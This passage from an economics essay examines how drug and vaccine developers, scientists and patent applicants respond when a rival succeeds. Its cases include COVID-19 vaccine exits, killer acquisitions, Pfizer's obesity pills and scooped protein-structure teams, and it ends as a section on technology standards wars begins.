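On 2 December 2020, the UK authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, becoming the first country to authorise one with Phase III results. The FDA authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's vaccine a week later. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs cells to make a protein from the virus.

Many competitors were already testing vaccines in people. WHO's *DRAFT landscape of COVID-19 candidate vaccines* (2020) listed 44 such vaccines on 19 October, and CGTN's *A closer look at COVID-19 candidate vaccines around the world* (2020) gives the WHO count for 10 December as 52. Independent Pharmacist reproduced figures for 29 December that add up to 63. Only seven of the 63 were RNA vaccines, while 19 contained proteins from the virus and nine contained inactivated virus.

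The number of vaccines in clinical trials kept rising, reaching 183 by 30 March 2023. The first authorisations did not stop new vaccines from entering trials, though developers had planned many of those trials before December 2020. WHO's *COVID-19 vaccine tracker and landscape* follows vaccines from preclinical work through Phase IV, but its totals don't show how many of the first 52 vaccines developers abandoned, or why. Evidence on abandonment therefore has to come from individual companies.

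The table gives the main decisions discussed here, with the reasons that developers gave.

| Developer and vaccine | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland and CSL, protein vaccine | Stopped, December 2020 | It caused false positive results on HIV tests |
| Merck, V590 and V591 | Stopped, January 2021 | Weak immune responses |
| Imperial College London, RNA vaccine | Dropped plans for an efficacy trial, January 2021 | Other vaccines were already reaching the public |
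| Sanofi, mRNA vaccine | Stopped before Phase III, September 2021 | The world already had enough mRNA vaccines |
| CureVac, CVnCoV | Withdrew its European application, October 2021 | Approval would come too late; a newer version was in development |
| Sanofi and GSK, protein vaccine | Delayed, December 2020, then continued | An improved formula was needed for older adults |
| Novavax, protein vaccine | Continued | High efficacy, and demand for an alternative to mRNA |

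### Which vaccine exits rivals caused

Sanofi's mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 is the clearest case of strategic termination. In an early trial, between 91% and 100% of participants had a strong rise in antibodies, and Sanofi reported no safety concerns. Sanofi stopped development because Pfizer and Moderna had already met the demand. It kept working on mRNA vaccines for influenza, so its rivals' success had removed the reason to finish this vaccine without making the technology less attractive.

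Rival vaccines also strongly influenced Imperial's decision not to begin an efficacy trial. The university said that its vaccine had shown promise but that mass vaccination made it the wrong time for a new trial. Results published later showed that many volunteers had made no detectable antibodies, so weak performance may have contributed more than the announcement suggested.

Merck's exit is harder to attribute to competition. Merck (2021) announced on 25 January that both of its vaccines had produced weaker immune responses in Phase I than natural infection does. IAVI (2021), the nonprofit that helped develop V590, reported that the response was also weaker than those reported for other COVID-19 vaccines. Merck therefore had a technical reason to stop, although testing another dose might have been worthwhile if nobody else had succeeded. The company turned to two COVID-19 treatments, and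 in March agreed to help manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

CureVac's vaccine also had a disappointing result. It was only 48% effective in the final analysis of its large trial in June 2021, below the WHO's 50% minimum. A direct comparison with Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines is unfair because the virus had changed since their trials, but CureVac would have struggled to sell its vaccine even with few competitors. When it withdrew its application for European approval on 12 October, it said that approval was unlikely before the second quarter of 2022. By then, it hoped to have a better vaccine, which it was developing with GSK, in late-stage trials. CureVac withdrew mainly because of its weak results, though its rivals' success also made further delay damaging.

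The Queensland vaccine had a flaw unrelated to competition. Its developers could have redesigned the vaccine, but they expected this to take about a year. That delay would have been easier to justify if no other vaccine had been close to approval.

i-Base, a British HIV treatment charity, argued after Merck's announcement that the world still needed new vaccines, including cheaper ones, single-dose ones and ones that were easier to transport. Demand had not disappeared in early 2021. In many poorer countries, people were still waiting for a first dose, although those countries could not pay as much as the first buyers.

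### Testing a vaccine when others are available

A placebo trial needs volunteers willing to risk receiving no protection. After the first authorisations, volunteers who qualified for an available vaccine had good reason to leave. i-Base argued that trial participants should be able to find out which injection they had received if the National Health Service offered them a vaccine.

Novavax began its main American trial in late December 2020, two weeks after the FDA had authorised the first vaccine. It gave the vaccine to two of every three participants, and from April 2021 it offered the vaccine to those who had received a placebo. The trial still had enough cases to show about 90% efficacy. Sanofi and GSK started their Phase III trial in May 2021 and recruited partly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where vaccines were scarcer.

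The first vaccines also allowed later ones to be tested in smaller trials. The French company Valneva compared the antibodies produced by its vaccine with those produced by AstraZeneca's in about 4,000 people, far fewer than a trial that had to wait for people to fall ill would have needed. Regulators accepted this because they already knew that AstraZeneca's vaccine worked. Cancer drug developers had no similar shortcut for showing that patients would live as long on a new drug as on an approved one, so an approved PD-1 drug raised the cost of testing a copy more than an authorised vaccine did.

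### Purchase contracts and national motives

Governments ordered vaccines from several developers at once because they expected some to fail. WHO's *COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) describes how COVAX, an international purchasing scheme, would invest in a broad range of vaccines so that companies could start manufacturing before they had results. In July 2020, the US promised up to $2.1 billion for Sanofi and GSK's vaccine and $1.6 billion for Novavax's.

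Such a contract can give a developer reason to continue after rivals succeed. Suppose a vaccine has a 60% chance of approval, would cost another 25 to finish, and is expected to earn 30 if approved. The developer should stop, since 60% of 30 is only 18. If a government has promised to pay 50 on approval, the developer should continue, since 60% of 50 is 30, which is 5 more than the remaining cost. A grant the developer has already received and can keep without finishing makes no difference, but a grant towards the remaining costs would encourage it to continue.

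Sanofi and GSK kept developing their COVID-19 vaccine despite serious delays. On 11 December 2020, the day the FDA first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, they announced that low levels of the active ingredient had left older adults with a weak immune response. Their new formula won European approval as a booster in November 2022. Novavax also continued through long manufacturing delays, winning authorisation in Europe in December 2021 and in the United States in July 2022. It had no other product on the market, which gave it another reason to continue.

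These cases do not prove that contracts caused companies to persist. Governments tended to choose the vaccines they thought most likely to work, and those developers would have been less likely to quit even without contracts. Contracts also did not guarantee sales. CureVac's agreement to supply the European Union with up to 405 million doses ended when it withdrew its application. The UK cancelled its order from Valneva in September 2021. Valneva continued developing its vaccine and won European approval the following June, but the EU then cut its order from as many as 60 million doses to 1.25 million.

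Novavax and Sanofi kept going and won approval for their COVID-19 vaccines, but demand had largely run out in rich countries by then, and they gained little lasting business. When the FDA authorised Novavax's vaccine, about two-thirds of Americans had already completed a first course of another vaccine. The US government ordered 3.2 million doses, compared with the 100 million in the 2020 agreement. Sanofi withdrew its vaccine from the European market in 2024 for commercial reasons.

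Some governments wanted their own vaccine even if others were available. Cuba stayed out of COVAX and authorised its own vaccines in 2021. China never authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for general use on the mainland, and approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, more than two years after the American ones. A rival's success barely reduces the value of such a project if the buyer wants national independence or will not buy the rival's product.

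## Company money and project portfolios

Vaccine purchase contracts encouraged developers to continue by making a finished vaccine worth more. The money a company already has determines whether it can pay to finish a project and whether managers can keep going when they ought to stop, but does not change the project's continuation value.

Two companies with identical drugs may therefore respond differently to the same rival. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of success, would pay 100 if it succeeded, and needs another 24 in spending, so its continuation value is 6. If a rival's success cuts the payoff to 70 without changing the drug's chances, the continuation value falls to −3. The table assumes that the managers of a one-drug company would accept a small loss to shareholders to keep the company open.

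| Company | Before the rival's success | After the rival's success |
|---|---|---|
| Many projects and plenty of cash | Continue | Stop |
| One project, 15 in cash | Continue | Continue, with 9 from investors in return for 43% of the payoff |
| One project, 2 in cash | Continue, if investors agree that the chance is 30% | Stop, because investors would have to put in 22 and could expect at most 21 back |

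In the middle row, the new investors break even and the existing shareholders lose 3. In the bottom row, lack of cash prevents that loss, but it can also end a good project. If investors had estimated the chance of success at only 20% before the rival's news, they would have expected at most 20 back and refused to provide the 22.

A rival's success could solve this problem if the two drugs share a technology. If the news raised investors' estimate of the company's chance of success from 20% to 35%, they could expect up to 24.5 from the smaller payoff, which would justify investing 22.

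### Small companies that carry on with weak drugs

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) tested whether companies with few projects are too slow to give them up. They followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with yearly revenue of $30 million or less as early-stage and the rest as mature, then split the early-stage companies into those with at least $30 million in cash and those with less.

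| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of these, entered Phase III within three years | 22 of 63 (34.9%) | 7 of 28 (25.0%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |

The early-stage companies' drugs also did worse in patients. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% of the mature companies' patients. The difference was not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, but it grew after adjusting for features of the drugs and trials.

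Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of early-stage companies are reluctant to end their only project because they might lose their jobs or the value of their specialised knowledge. Senior managers at a mature company choose among many drugs and have less reason to favour any one. A larger partner made little difference, although 62.5% of the early-stage companies' drugs had one.

Early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as mature companies' drugs, and those that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million. This suggests that the alternative explanation, that early-stage companies were taking sensible risks on drugs with larger payoffs, is wrong. The sales comparison is weak evidence, though, because it includes only seven drugs from early-stage companies and a large company can probably sell more of the same drug.

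A lower standard for entering Phase II is at most part of the explanation. Counting from Phase I, mature companies took about 16% of their drugs into Phase III within these time limits, and early-stage companies took about 8%. If both groups had started with equally good drugs, the less selective group should have taken at least as large a share to Phase III. The early-stage companies probably had weaker drugs from the start, and some may have lacked the money for Phase III. An average Phase III trial cost $86 million, and three-quarters of the early-stage companies had less than that in cash.

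The study does not measure responses to rivals, but a manager who continues a project after disappointing results from the company's own trial seems likely to continue after a competitor succeeds too.

### When a shortage of money ends a project

Hsu and colleagues found that the 2007 disclosure law increased suspensions most among companies short of money. That fits the bottom row of the first table, but we can't tell from it whether those companies dropped bad projects or good ones.

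Mace (2023), in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, used stock market movements, which over a couple of months have little to do with whether a particular drug works. Of 576 drugs for which public companies announced a Phase I trial between 2008 and 2015, 27% never reached Phase II. Drugs were about 11 percentage points more likely to stop after Phase I if the market fell in the 60 days after the announcement. Mace calls this a 40% fall in the chance of continuing, but that figure is relative to the 27% of drugs that stopped. Relative to the 73% that continued, the fall is about 15%.

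Drugs that survived a market fall were no more likely to reach later trials, so companies do not seem to have been dropping only their worst projects. The effect was weaker for companies that found a development partner and absent for private companies. Mace found no reliable effect for drugs in Phase II or III.

The evidence for a shortage of money is incomplete. Companies with small cash reserves did not react significantly more than others. A falling market also raises the return that investors demand, which lowers the value of continuing a project even if the company can pay for it. When Mace combined drugs by company and year, the 60-day effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

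Some companies have said openly that they stopped a project for lack of money. In 2009, Marshall Edwards cut short a trial of its ovarian cancer drug phenoxodiol, saying that it was "most unlikely" to raise enough money to finish. The company had about $23 million left.

The two studies are compatible. Companies persist with a drug because they have nothing else to work on, and a shortage of money limits how long they can. A trailing developer with one drug and enough cash for the next trial is therefore the most likely to persist after the expected value of continuing has turned negative. A developer that must raise money soon has to convince investors, who may stop a hopeless project or a promising one.

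### Escalation of commitment

Managers may also persist because they have already invested a great deal, a pattern called escalation of commitment. Guler's *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007) examines this pattern in venture capital firms, which fund young companies in rounds and can stop after any round. The firms became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds, even when the expected return had fallen. Guler attributes this partly to pressure from colleagues and other investors.

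Escalation is hard to separate from good judgement, because people usually invest most in the projects they have most reason to believe in. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, therefore looked at unexpected delays in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects of US-based companies. They compared the date each company expected to complete a phase with the actual completion date. The average phase finished nearly a year late.

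Companies were less likely to stop a project after a longer delay. A one-standard-deviation increase in delay lowered the chance of termination by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. A delay uses up patent life and gives competitors time to get ahead, so if anything it should make stopping more attractive.

A company might have taken longer because it was learning something useful about the drug, so Guenzel and Liu used delays caused by crowding at trial sites, where other companies' trials compete for staff and patients. These delays had a similar effect. This approach could still mislead if sites become crowded because a field is promising, but the result held when they counted only crowding from trials in unrelated diseases.

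The effect was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the beginning and end of the phase. It was also stronger when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price. A lack of other projects or money did not explain the effect, so this cause of persistence differs from the one that Guedj and Scharfstein propose.

A company whose project is delayed is more likely to be behind when a competitor succeeds. If the delay has also made its managers less willing to quit, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the competitor's success encouraged them to continue.

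Large companies can create similar pressure through pay. In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) found that the share of drug companies in their sample that rewarded managers for meeting research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals often include moving a set number of drugs into the next phase. In companies that paid managers this way, drugs developed internally were less likely to succeed in Phase II than drugs licensed from others. Da Rin and colleagues conclude that managers advanced weaker drugs to meet their targets. Mature companies are therefore not always as selective as Guedj and Scharfstein's comparison suggests.

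Licensing contracts can also keep a project going, because they limit a company's freedom to stop developing a licensed drug for strategic reasons. After a rival succeeds, a company may therefore drop an internal project but continue an equally unprofitable licensed one.

### Other projects in the same company

A large company can compare each project with its others. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2007), in *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio*, estimated a drug's value to its developer from the change in the company's stock market value when the drug failed in Phase III. A drug was worth less if the company had others aimed at the same market, or if many of the company's projects needed the same development resources.

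Part of the reason is that a second drug can replace one that fails. Merck, for example, stopped developing aprepitant for depression in November 2003 after it failed in Phase III, though the company was already selling the drug for nausea. In the trial records that Girotra and colleagues used, a depression drug in Phase II had about a 25% chance of passing its remaining trials. A company with one such back-up would have a 25% chance of replacing a failed drug, and a company with two would have a 44% chance if their outcomes were independent.

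The outcomes of drugs with the same mechanism are often not independent. Girotra and colleagues assumed independence because they lacked the data to measure how strongly the outcomes were correlated.

A company with a back-up drug can more easily drop one drug after a rival succeeds, because it can keep whichever has the better chance against the new competitor. A company with only one drug must leave the market if it abandons that drug.

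Sharing staff between projects can give a large company reason to stop a project that a small one should finish. For example, a project worth 15 might take scientists away from another worth 100, delaying it by a year and reducing its value by 8. The company should do both. If a rival's success cuts the first project's value to 5, the company should drop it, because 5 is less than the 8 the other project would lose. A company with no other project should still finish it.

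A sales force can have the opposite effect. Chan, Nickerson and Owan (2007), in *Strategic Management of R&D Pipelines with Cospecialized Investments and Technology Markets*, model how a company's choice of projects depends on the rest of its pipeline, on specialised assets such as a sales force, and on how costly it is to buy or license drugs. Suppose a late drug would bring in 40, with 20 still to spend on development. A company that must spend another 25 building a sales team would lose 5, while one whose existing team has spare time would gain 20. The second company has good reason to stay in the market after a rival succeeds, and to look for another company's drug to buy or license if its own fails.

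In *Find and Replace* (2021), Krieger, Li and Thakor studied how companies responded to public FDA warnings about drugs they were already selling. The companies increased their research spending, mainly by buying projects from outside rather than starting new ones. Those with weak pipelines did most of the buying.

Losing sales to a rival's new drug could have the same effect as a safety warning, because it also leaves a company with revenue to replace and a sales force to keep busy. But a safety warning weakens one product without introducing a better one, and it may also make the whole area look riskier. *Find and Replace* reports that competing developers moved resources away from the affected areas, even though the warning had weakened a product they would have had to compete with.

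### When the leader buys a competitor's project

A trailing developer's project may also end because the leader has bought it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses its title phrase for deals in which a company buys a project to stop it from becoming a competitor.

Such a deal can be profitable for both companies. Suppose a small company's drug would earn 40, including 30 from sales that the leader now makes, and needs another 20 to finish. The project is worth 20 to the small company, which should continue. If the leader owned the drug, finishing it would cost 20 and add only 10 to the leader's revenue, so the leader should stop it. The leader can buy the project for 25, end it and avoid losing 30 in sales. Both companies gain, but patients lose a potential treatment.

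Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class with the same mechanism. After overlapping acquisitions, projects were 23.4% less likely to remain in development than projects bought by companies without an overlap. Before the acquisitions, the two groups had been developed at similar rates.

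The drop was concentrated among buyers that had few competitors and a long time left on their own drug's patent, and so had the most to protect. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities. This is evidence of intent, since a company that changed its mind only after buying a drug would have had no special reason to keep the price below the limit.

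Innocent explanations fit the evidence less well. The result held for companies with only one drug, so buyers weren't just keeping the best of several projects. Hiring the scientists did not seem to be the motive either, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. The estimate comes from comparing groups, so it does not identify individual killer acquisitions. One likely example is Questcor's 2013 purchase of the US rights to Synacthen, a competitor to its drug Acthar. Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, which is used for infantile spasms and other conditions, and it did not develop Synacthen. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the purchase had prevented a challenge to the monopoly.

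These deals could make the discouragement effect look larger than it is. They remove projects that share a market and a technology with a successful drug, and the incentive to make them is strongest when that drug has few competitors, as it does just after the first approval in a class. A researcher who recorded only that a project had stopped might conclude that its developer had given up, when the leader had paid to end it. Studies of abandonment should therefore track who owned each project when it ended and what else the owner was selling.

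### Pfizer's obesity drugs

Pfizer left and re-entered the race for new obesity drugs within a few months, if we count only its most advanced project. By 2025, Novo Nordisk's Wegovy and Eli Lilly's Zepbound, weekly injections that imitate the appetite-reducing hormone GLP-1, were already on the market. Pfizer had been developing pills that act on the same target. It dropped one, lotiglipron, in June 2023 because of raised liver enzymes, and a twice-daily version of another, danuglipron, in December 2023 after more than half of the patients in a trial had stopped taking it.

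Pfizer ended all development of danuglipron on 14 April 2025. One participant in a trial of a once-daily version had suffered a possible drug-related liver injury, which resolved after the participant stopped taking the pill. Pfizer said raised liver enzymes were no more common overall than with approved drugs of this type, and that it had also considered advice from regulators.

Pfizer gave a technical reason for dropping danuglipron, though competition probably made the risk harder to accept. Doctors already had two effective alternatives, and a drug that millions of people might take for years has to be very safe. Three days later, Lilly reported a successful Phase III trial of its own GLP-1 pill, orforglipron, with no sign of liver damage, which showed that danuglipron's problem did not affect every GLP-1 pill. The report came too late to have caused Pfizer's decision, although Lilly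 had published promising Phase II results in 2023.

Pfizer still had an earlier-stage obesity pill that worked differently, so it never left the field entirely. In September 2025 it agreed to buy Metsera, a small company developing longer-acting injections, for $4.9 billion plus later payments if the drugs met certain goals. Novo Nordisk then made a higher offer. Pfizer won in November with a bid worth up to $10 billion.

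Pfizer's willingness to pay that much indicates that it had abandoned danuglipron because it had lost confidence in that molecule, not because it lacked money or thought rivals had left too little of the market to be worth pursuing. Metsera's leading drug had a possible advantage over the approved injections because patients might need it only once a month. Pfizer also needed new revenue. Its sales had fallen from about $100 billion in 2022 to $58.5 billion in 2023 as demand for its COVID-19 products declined, and several of its best-selling drugs were due to lose patent protection later in the decade.

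Pfizer had no obesity drug on the market to protect, so it had little reason to buy Metsera's projects just to end them. Novo Nordisk already sold the obesity drug Wegovy, and in a lawsuit during the bidding, Pfizer accused it of trying to suppress a young competitor, which Novo Nordisk denied. The FTC also raised concerns about the structure of Novo Nordisk's offer. If Novo Nordisk had won and later stopped Metsera's drugs, it would have been hard to tell whether it was protecting Wegovy or responding to disappointing results.

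## Scientists and inventors who lose a priority race

Pfizer gave up danuglipron but stayed in obesity research. Researchers who lose a race for priority, the credit for finding something first, also choose how much to give up. One team scoops another by publishing the same result first, and an inventor can scoop a competitor by filing for a patent first. The losers may abandon the paper, the line of research or even a career in science.

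### Finding the losers

Scooped teams are usually hard to count, because a team that drops its paper doesn't appear in the journals. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, solved this problem for structural biology by using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require teams to upload a protein's structure to the archive before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year, so researchers can also identify abandoned papers.

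Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and published two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

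Which team finished first was close to random. Laboratory accidents and slow reviewers can decide such a race, and teams usually don't know how far their competitors have got. Winners were more likely to come from a top-50 university (28% compared with 22%), but the two teams' data were almost equal in quality. Track records predicted only about 6% more citations for winners than for losers. Adjusting for the differences between teams reduced the losers' estimated loss of citations from about 25% to 21%.

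### The cost to the paper and the career

Few teams abandoned a finished paper because they lost the race. Winners published 87.9% of their projects, and losing lowered that rate by 2.6 percentage points. The experiments were already complete, and a team rejected by a leading journal could submit to a less prestigious one.

Scooped papers were less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals (about 26%, down from 32%) and received 21% fewer citations over five years. The losing paper still received about 44% of the combined citations of the two competing papers, a far larger share than in winner-takes-all models.

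Most of the citation loss was due to the journal in which the scooped paper appeared. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the scooped one received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% after adjusting for the journal. Scooped papers occasionally appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the competitor's structure came out. *PLoS Biology*, by contrast, has a policy of considering scooped papers.

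Hill and Stein also followed the scientists for five years, not counting the paper that came from the race. They defined novices as scientists who had first published no more than seven years before the race.

| Effect of losing over the next five years | All scientists | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing another protein structure | 70.2% falls by 4.2 points | 35.6% falls by 4.0 points | 83.9% falls by 4.0 points |
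| Chance of publishing anything in the life sciences or medicine | 84.1% falls by 1.8 points | 46.9% falls by 5.8 points | 99.0% falls by 0.6 points |
| Citations to later work | 20% lower | 34% lower | 16% lower |

The first row is the best measure of whether scientists abandoned a line of research, and the second of whether they left science. Veterans sometimes stopped working on protein structures but almost never stopped publishing. Novices were more likely to stop publishing altogether, though not always by choice, since a junior scientist with a weaker publication record may fail to find a job. The difference between novices and veterans in later citations is less certain, because the margins of error are wide.

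Scientists who lost but kept publishing produced about as many papers as the winners. The estimated effects after ten years were smaller and too imprecise to be conclusive.

A well-known team loses less credit than a lesser-known one when it comes second. When two teams had similar reputations, the winner received about 55% of their combined citations. The winner's share was 65% when a well-known team beat a lesser-known one, but only 46% when the lesser-known team won, so the well-known team got more citations even when it finished second.

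### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and that a competitor then published the same result in *Science*. The table compares the average answers with the archive's records. The last column covers the races most like this scenario. In those races, a team lost soon after uploading its structure, and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

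| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competitor publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists were far too pessimistic about all three. Some of the gap in the first row may arise because a scientist might feel scooped by a paper that overlaps in a way the archive does not record. Only 9% of the scientists surveyed responded, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Even so, only 6% of respondents said they would abandon the paper.

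Exaggerated fears of losing could matter more before a race than after it. A scientist who expects to lose 59% of the citations may avoid a popular protein, and records of races would not include that decision.

### Teams that lose before they finish

A team that is still working when its competitor publishes has more reason to stop, because it would have to pay for the remaining work. Hill and Stein identified 1,778 projects in which a team had collected x-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when the winner's structure came out.

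Teams that lost the race before uploading their protein structure took about 1.4 years longer between collecting their data and releasing the structure than teams that lost after uploading. They were more likely to put several proteins in one paper, and the titles of their papers referred more often to a protein's function or mechanism and less often to its structure. They had shifted from describing the protein's shape to explaining what it does. Part of the delay probably arose because slower teams are more likely to be unfinished when the winner publishes.

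The winner's result also made the remaining work easier. Crystallographers can use a known structure as a starting point for solving a similar one, a technique called molecular replacement. Teams that lost before uploading their own structure were 8 percentage points more likely to use it than teams that lost afterwards. A rival's success can therefore reduce the work a trailing team has left, whereas Keytruda's success added work for companies that had to test their drugs against it.

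The number of unfinished projects that end when a competitor wins is still unknown. A team appears in the archive only if it eventually uploads a structure, so a team that gave up after reading the winner's paper would be missing. Hill and Stein's finding that trailing teams expand their projects therefore applies only to teams that persisted.

### Patent races

Inventors can lose a race without knowing it, because the US patent office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) counted two applications as a race if they were filed within 18 months of each other and the examiner rejected some of the later one's claims because the earlier one already described the invention. By this definition, 10–11% of patents were in a race.

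Thompson and Kuhn estimated the effect of winning using only pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other. The order of filing in these pairs seems close to random, since the 100 companies with the most patents in the sample won about half of their races.

About 67% of losing applicants in one sample still received a patent, usually a narrower one. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent that included a way of identifying events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies received patents, but Pacesetter's covered less than it had wanted.

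The other 33% abandoned their applications. Thompson and Kuhn give the abandonment rate for winners as about 12% in one part of the paper and 17.9% in another, and estimate that losing raises the rate by 13 percentage points. MIT Sloan reports that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon their invention, which fits only the 12% figure. MIT Sloan also treats abandoning a patent application as abandoning the invention, but a company can continue to develop a product that it cannot patent.

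Thompson and Kuhn found that winning a patent race increased a company's follow-on research, which they measured by counting how often its later patents cited its own patent from the race. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do such work and did 14% more of it. Winners' later patents were also closer in wording to the original, which suggests that losers were moving to neighbouring technologies or looking for another way to achieve the same result.

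These estimates exclude races in which either company abandoned its application, so they probably understate how much losing reduces follow-on work. They also compare losers with winners, not with companies that had no competitor, so a loser might do 14% less than a winner and still do more than it would have without the race.

### Why losers may innovate more

*Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) seems to contradict Thompson and Kuhn. Hong also used simultaneous patent applications, but found that leading technology companies innovated more after losing a race than after winning one. The effect was stronger in companies with more short-term investors and in those whose chief executives were less protected from shareholder pressure. Hong attributes this to managers wanting to prove themselves to shareholders after a loss.

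In *Innovation after Failure*, Hong (2022) treated filing slightly too late as bad luck and used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how companies responded. Hong argued that shareholders who do not watch a company closely may mistake bad luck for poor management, so its managers work harder to make up for the loss.

Both sets of findings can be true because Thompson and Kuhn measured work related to the disputed invention, while Hong measured innovation across the whole company. Suppose the winner of a race later files 114 patents related to the invention and 1,000 others, while the loser files 100 related patents and 1,050 others. The winner has filed 14% more related patents, but the loser has filed more in total (1,150 to 1,114).

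Thompson and Kuhn found no effect of a single race on a company's research spending or profits, and argued that none should be expected because large companies win and lose so many races. But Hong's result depends on managers responding to a loss that is small for the company as a whole. Managers might respond by getting more patents out of the same budget, which would reconcile the two studies. Alternatively, the leading technology companies Hong studied may be more sensitive to losing.

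### When competitors hide their failures

Drug companies must disclose many of their trial results, but scientists rarely publish failed attempts. A team that hears nothing from a competitor therefore can't tell whether the competitor is still working or has found a fatal flaw and quit. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) models this problem with several teams investigating the same idea, which is either good or bad. If the idea is bad, each team may discover the flaw, but the discovery only sometimes becomes public.

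Suppose two teams think an idea has a 50% chance of being right. If it is wrong, each team has a 60% chance of finding the flaw within a year. After a year, a team that has found no flaw should raise its estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. The table uses invented numbers to show how its competitor's silence should change that estimate.

| What the team knows about its competitor | Chance that the idea is right |
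|---|---|
| It would have announced a flaw | 86% |
| It would have hidden a flaw, and it is too early for it to have published a success | 71% |
| It would have hidden a flaw, but otherwise had a 50% chance of publishing by now | 61% |

The competitor's silence should make the team more confident in the first row, because it means that the competitor has found no flaw either, but less confident in the last row, because a competitor that had found nothing wrong might well have published already. If success would pay 100 and the project still needed 65 in spending, the team should continue at a 71% chance of success but stop at 61%, even before allowing for the risk of coming second.

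Research costs nothing in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, so a team that becomes more doubtful waits for more evidence instead of quitting. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021), an earlier draft, argued that this caution could make keeping failures secret preferable for someone mainly concerned with avoiding failed projects. The 2025 version finds that disclosing failures makes no difference to overall welfare if the competitors are identical and the winner takes everything. Teams learn faster when failures are public, but they also commit sooner.

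The model applies better to an uncertain theory than to a protein structure. A protein certainly has a shape, so a competitor's failure to find it is better evidence that the experiment is difficult than that there is no answer.

### How scientists differ from companies

Scientists who lose a race may persist because they keep their skills and some of the credit, but companies that lose also often keep more than their skills. Most losing patent applicants still receive a patent, and Régnier and Ridley estimate that the second drug in a class gets about 34% of prescriptions. The average scooped paper does somewhat better, with 44% of citations. But scooped papers that came out about eight months after the winning paper received only half as many citations as it did, or a third of the combined total, which is close to the second drug's share.

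The amount of work and money still needed probably explains more of the difference. Most scooped teams in Hill and Stein's main sample only had to get a paper through review, so finishing made sense even for modest credit. A drug company that learns of a rival's success before Phase III still has to pay for its most expensive trial. The closest scientific equivalent is a team that is scooped before finishing its experiments, but the archive cannot show which of those teams quit.

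A company keeps little more than its skills when buyers no longer want its product. Sanofi's mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 earned nothing, but the company could use the same technology for influenza. A company with only one project may be unable to reuse its skills this way, because they belong largely to its staff, who may leave when the money runs out. Scientists take their skills with them, although novices may not find another job where they can use them.

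## Companies that lose a technology standards war

In a technology standards war, companies sell incompatible products that do the same job, such as two kinds of video player, and each tries to make its own the one that everybody uses. The loser may be left with almost nothing. By contrast, researchers who are scooped still get some credit for their paper, and several companies can profitably sell drugs in the same class.

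### Network effects and tipping

Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, explain that a product has a network effect when consumers value it more as more people buy identical or compatible products. In a telephone network the benefit is direct, because each new subscriber is another person to call. With video players the benefit is indirect. As more people own a player, film studios have more reason to release films in its format, which makes the player more useful.

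Suppose video players A and B are equally good and cost the same, but A has 12,000 users and B has 8,000. Each 1,000 users in A's lead adds 1 to the extra amount a buyer would pay for A over B, because more films come out for A. Leaving films aside, buyers' tastes are spread evenly from those who would pay 20 more for A to those who would pay 20 more for B. The table tracks the next 50,000 buyers.

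| Group of 10,000 buyers | A's lead when they buy | Share choosing A | Price cut B needs to stop A's lead growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 60% | 4 |
| Second | 6,000 | 65% | 6 |
| Third | 9,000 | 72.5% | 9 |
| Fourth | 13,500 | 84% | 13.5 |
| Fifth | 20,250 | 100% | 20.25 |

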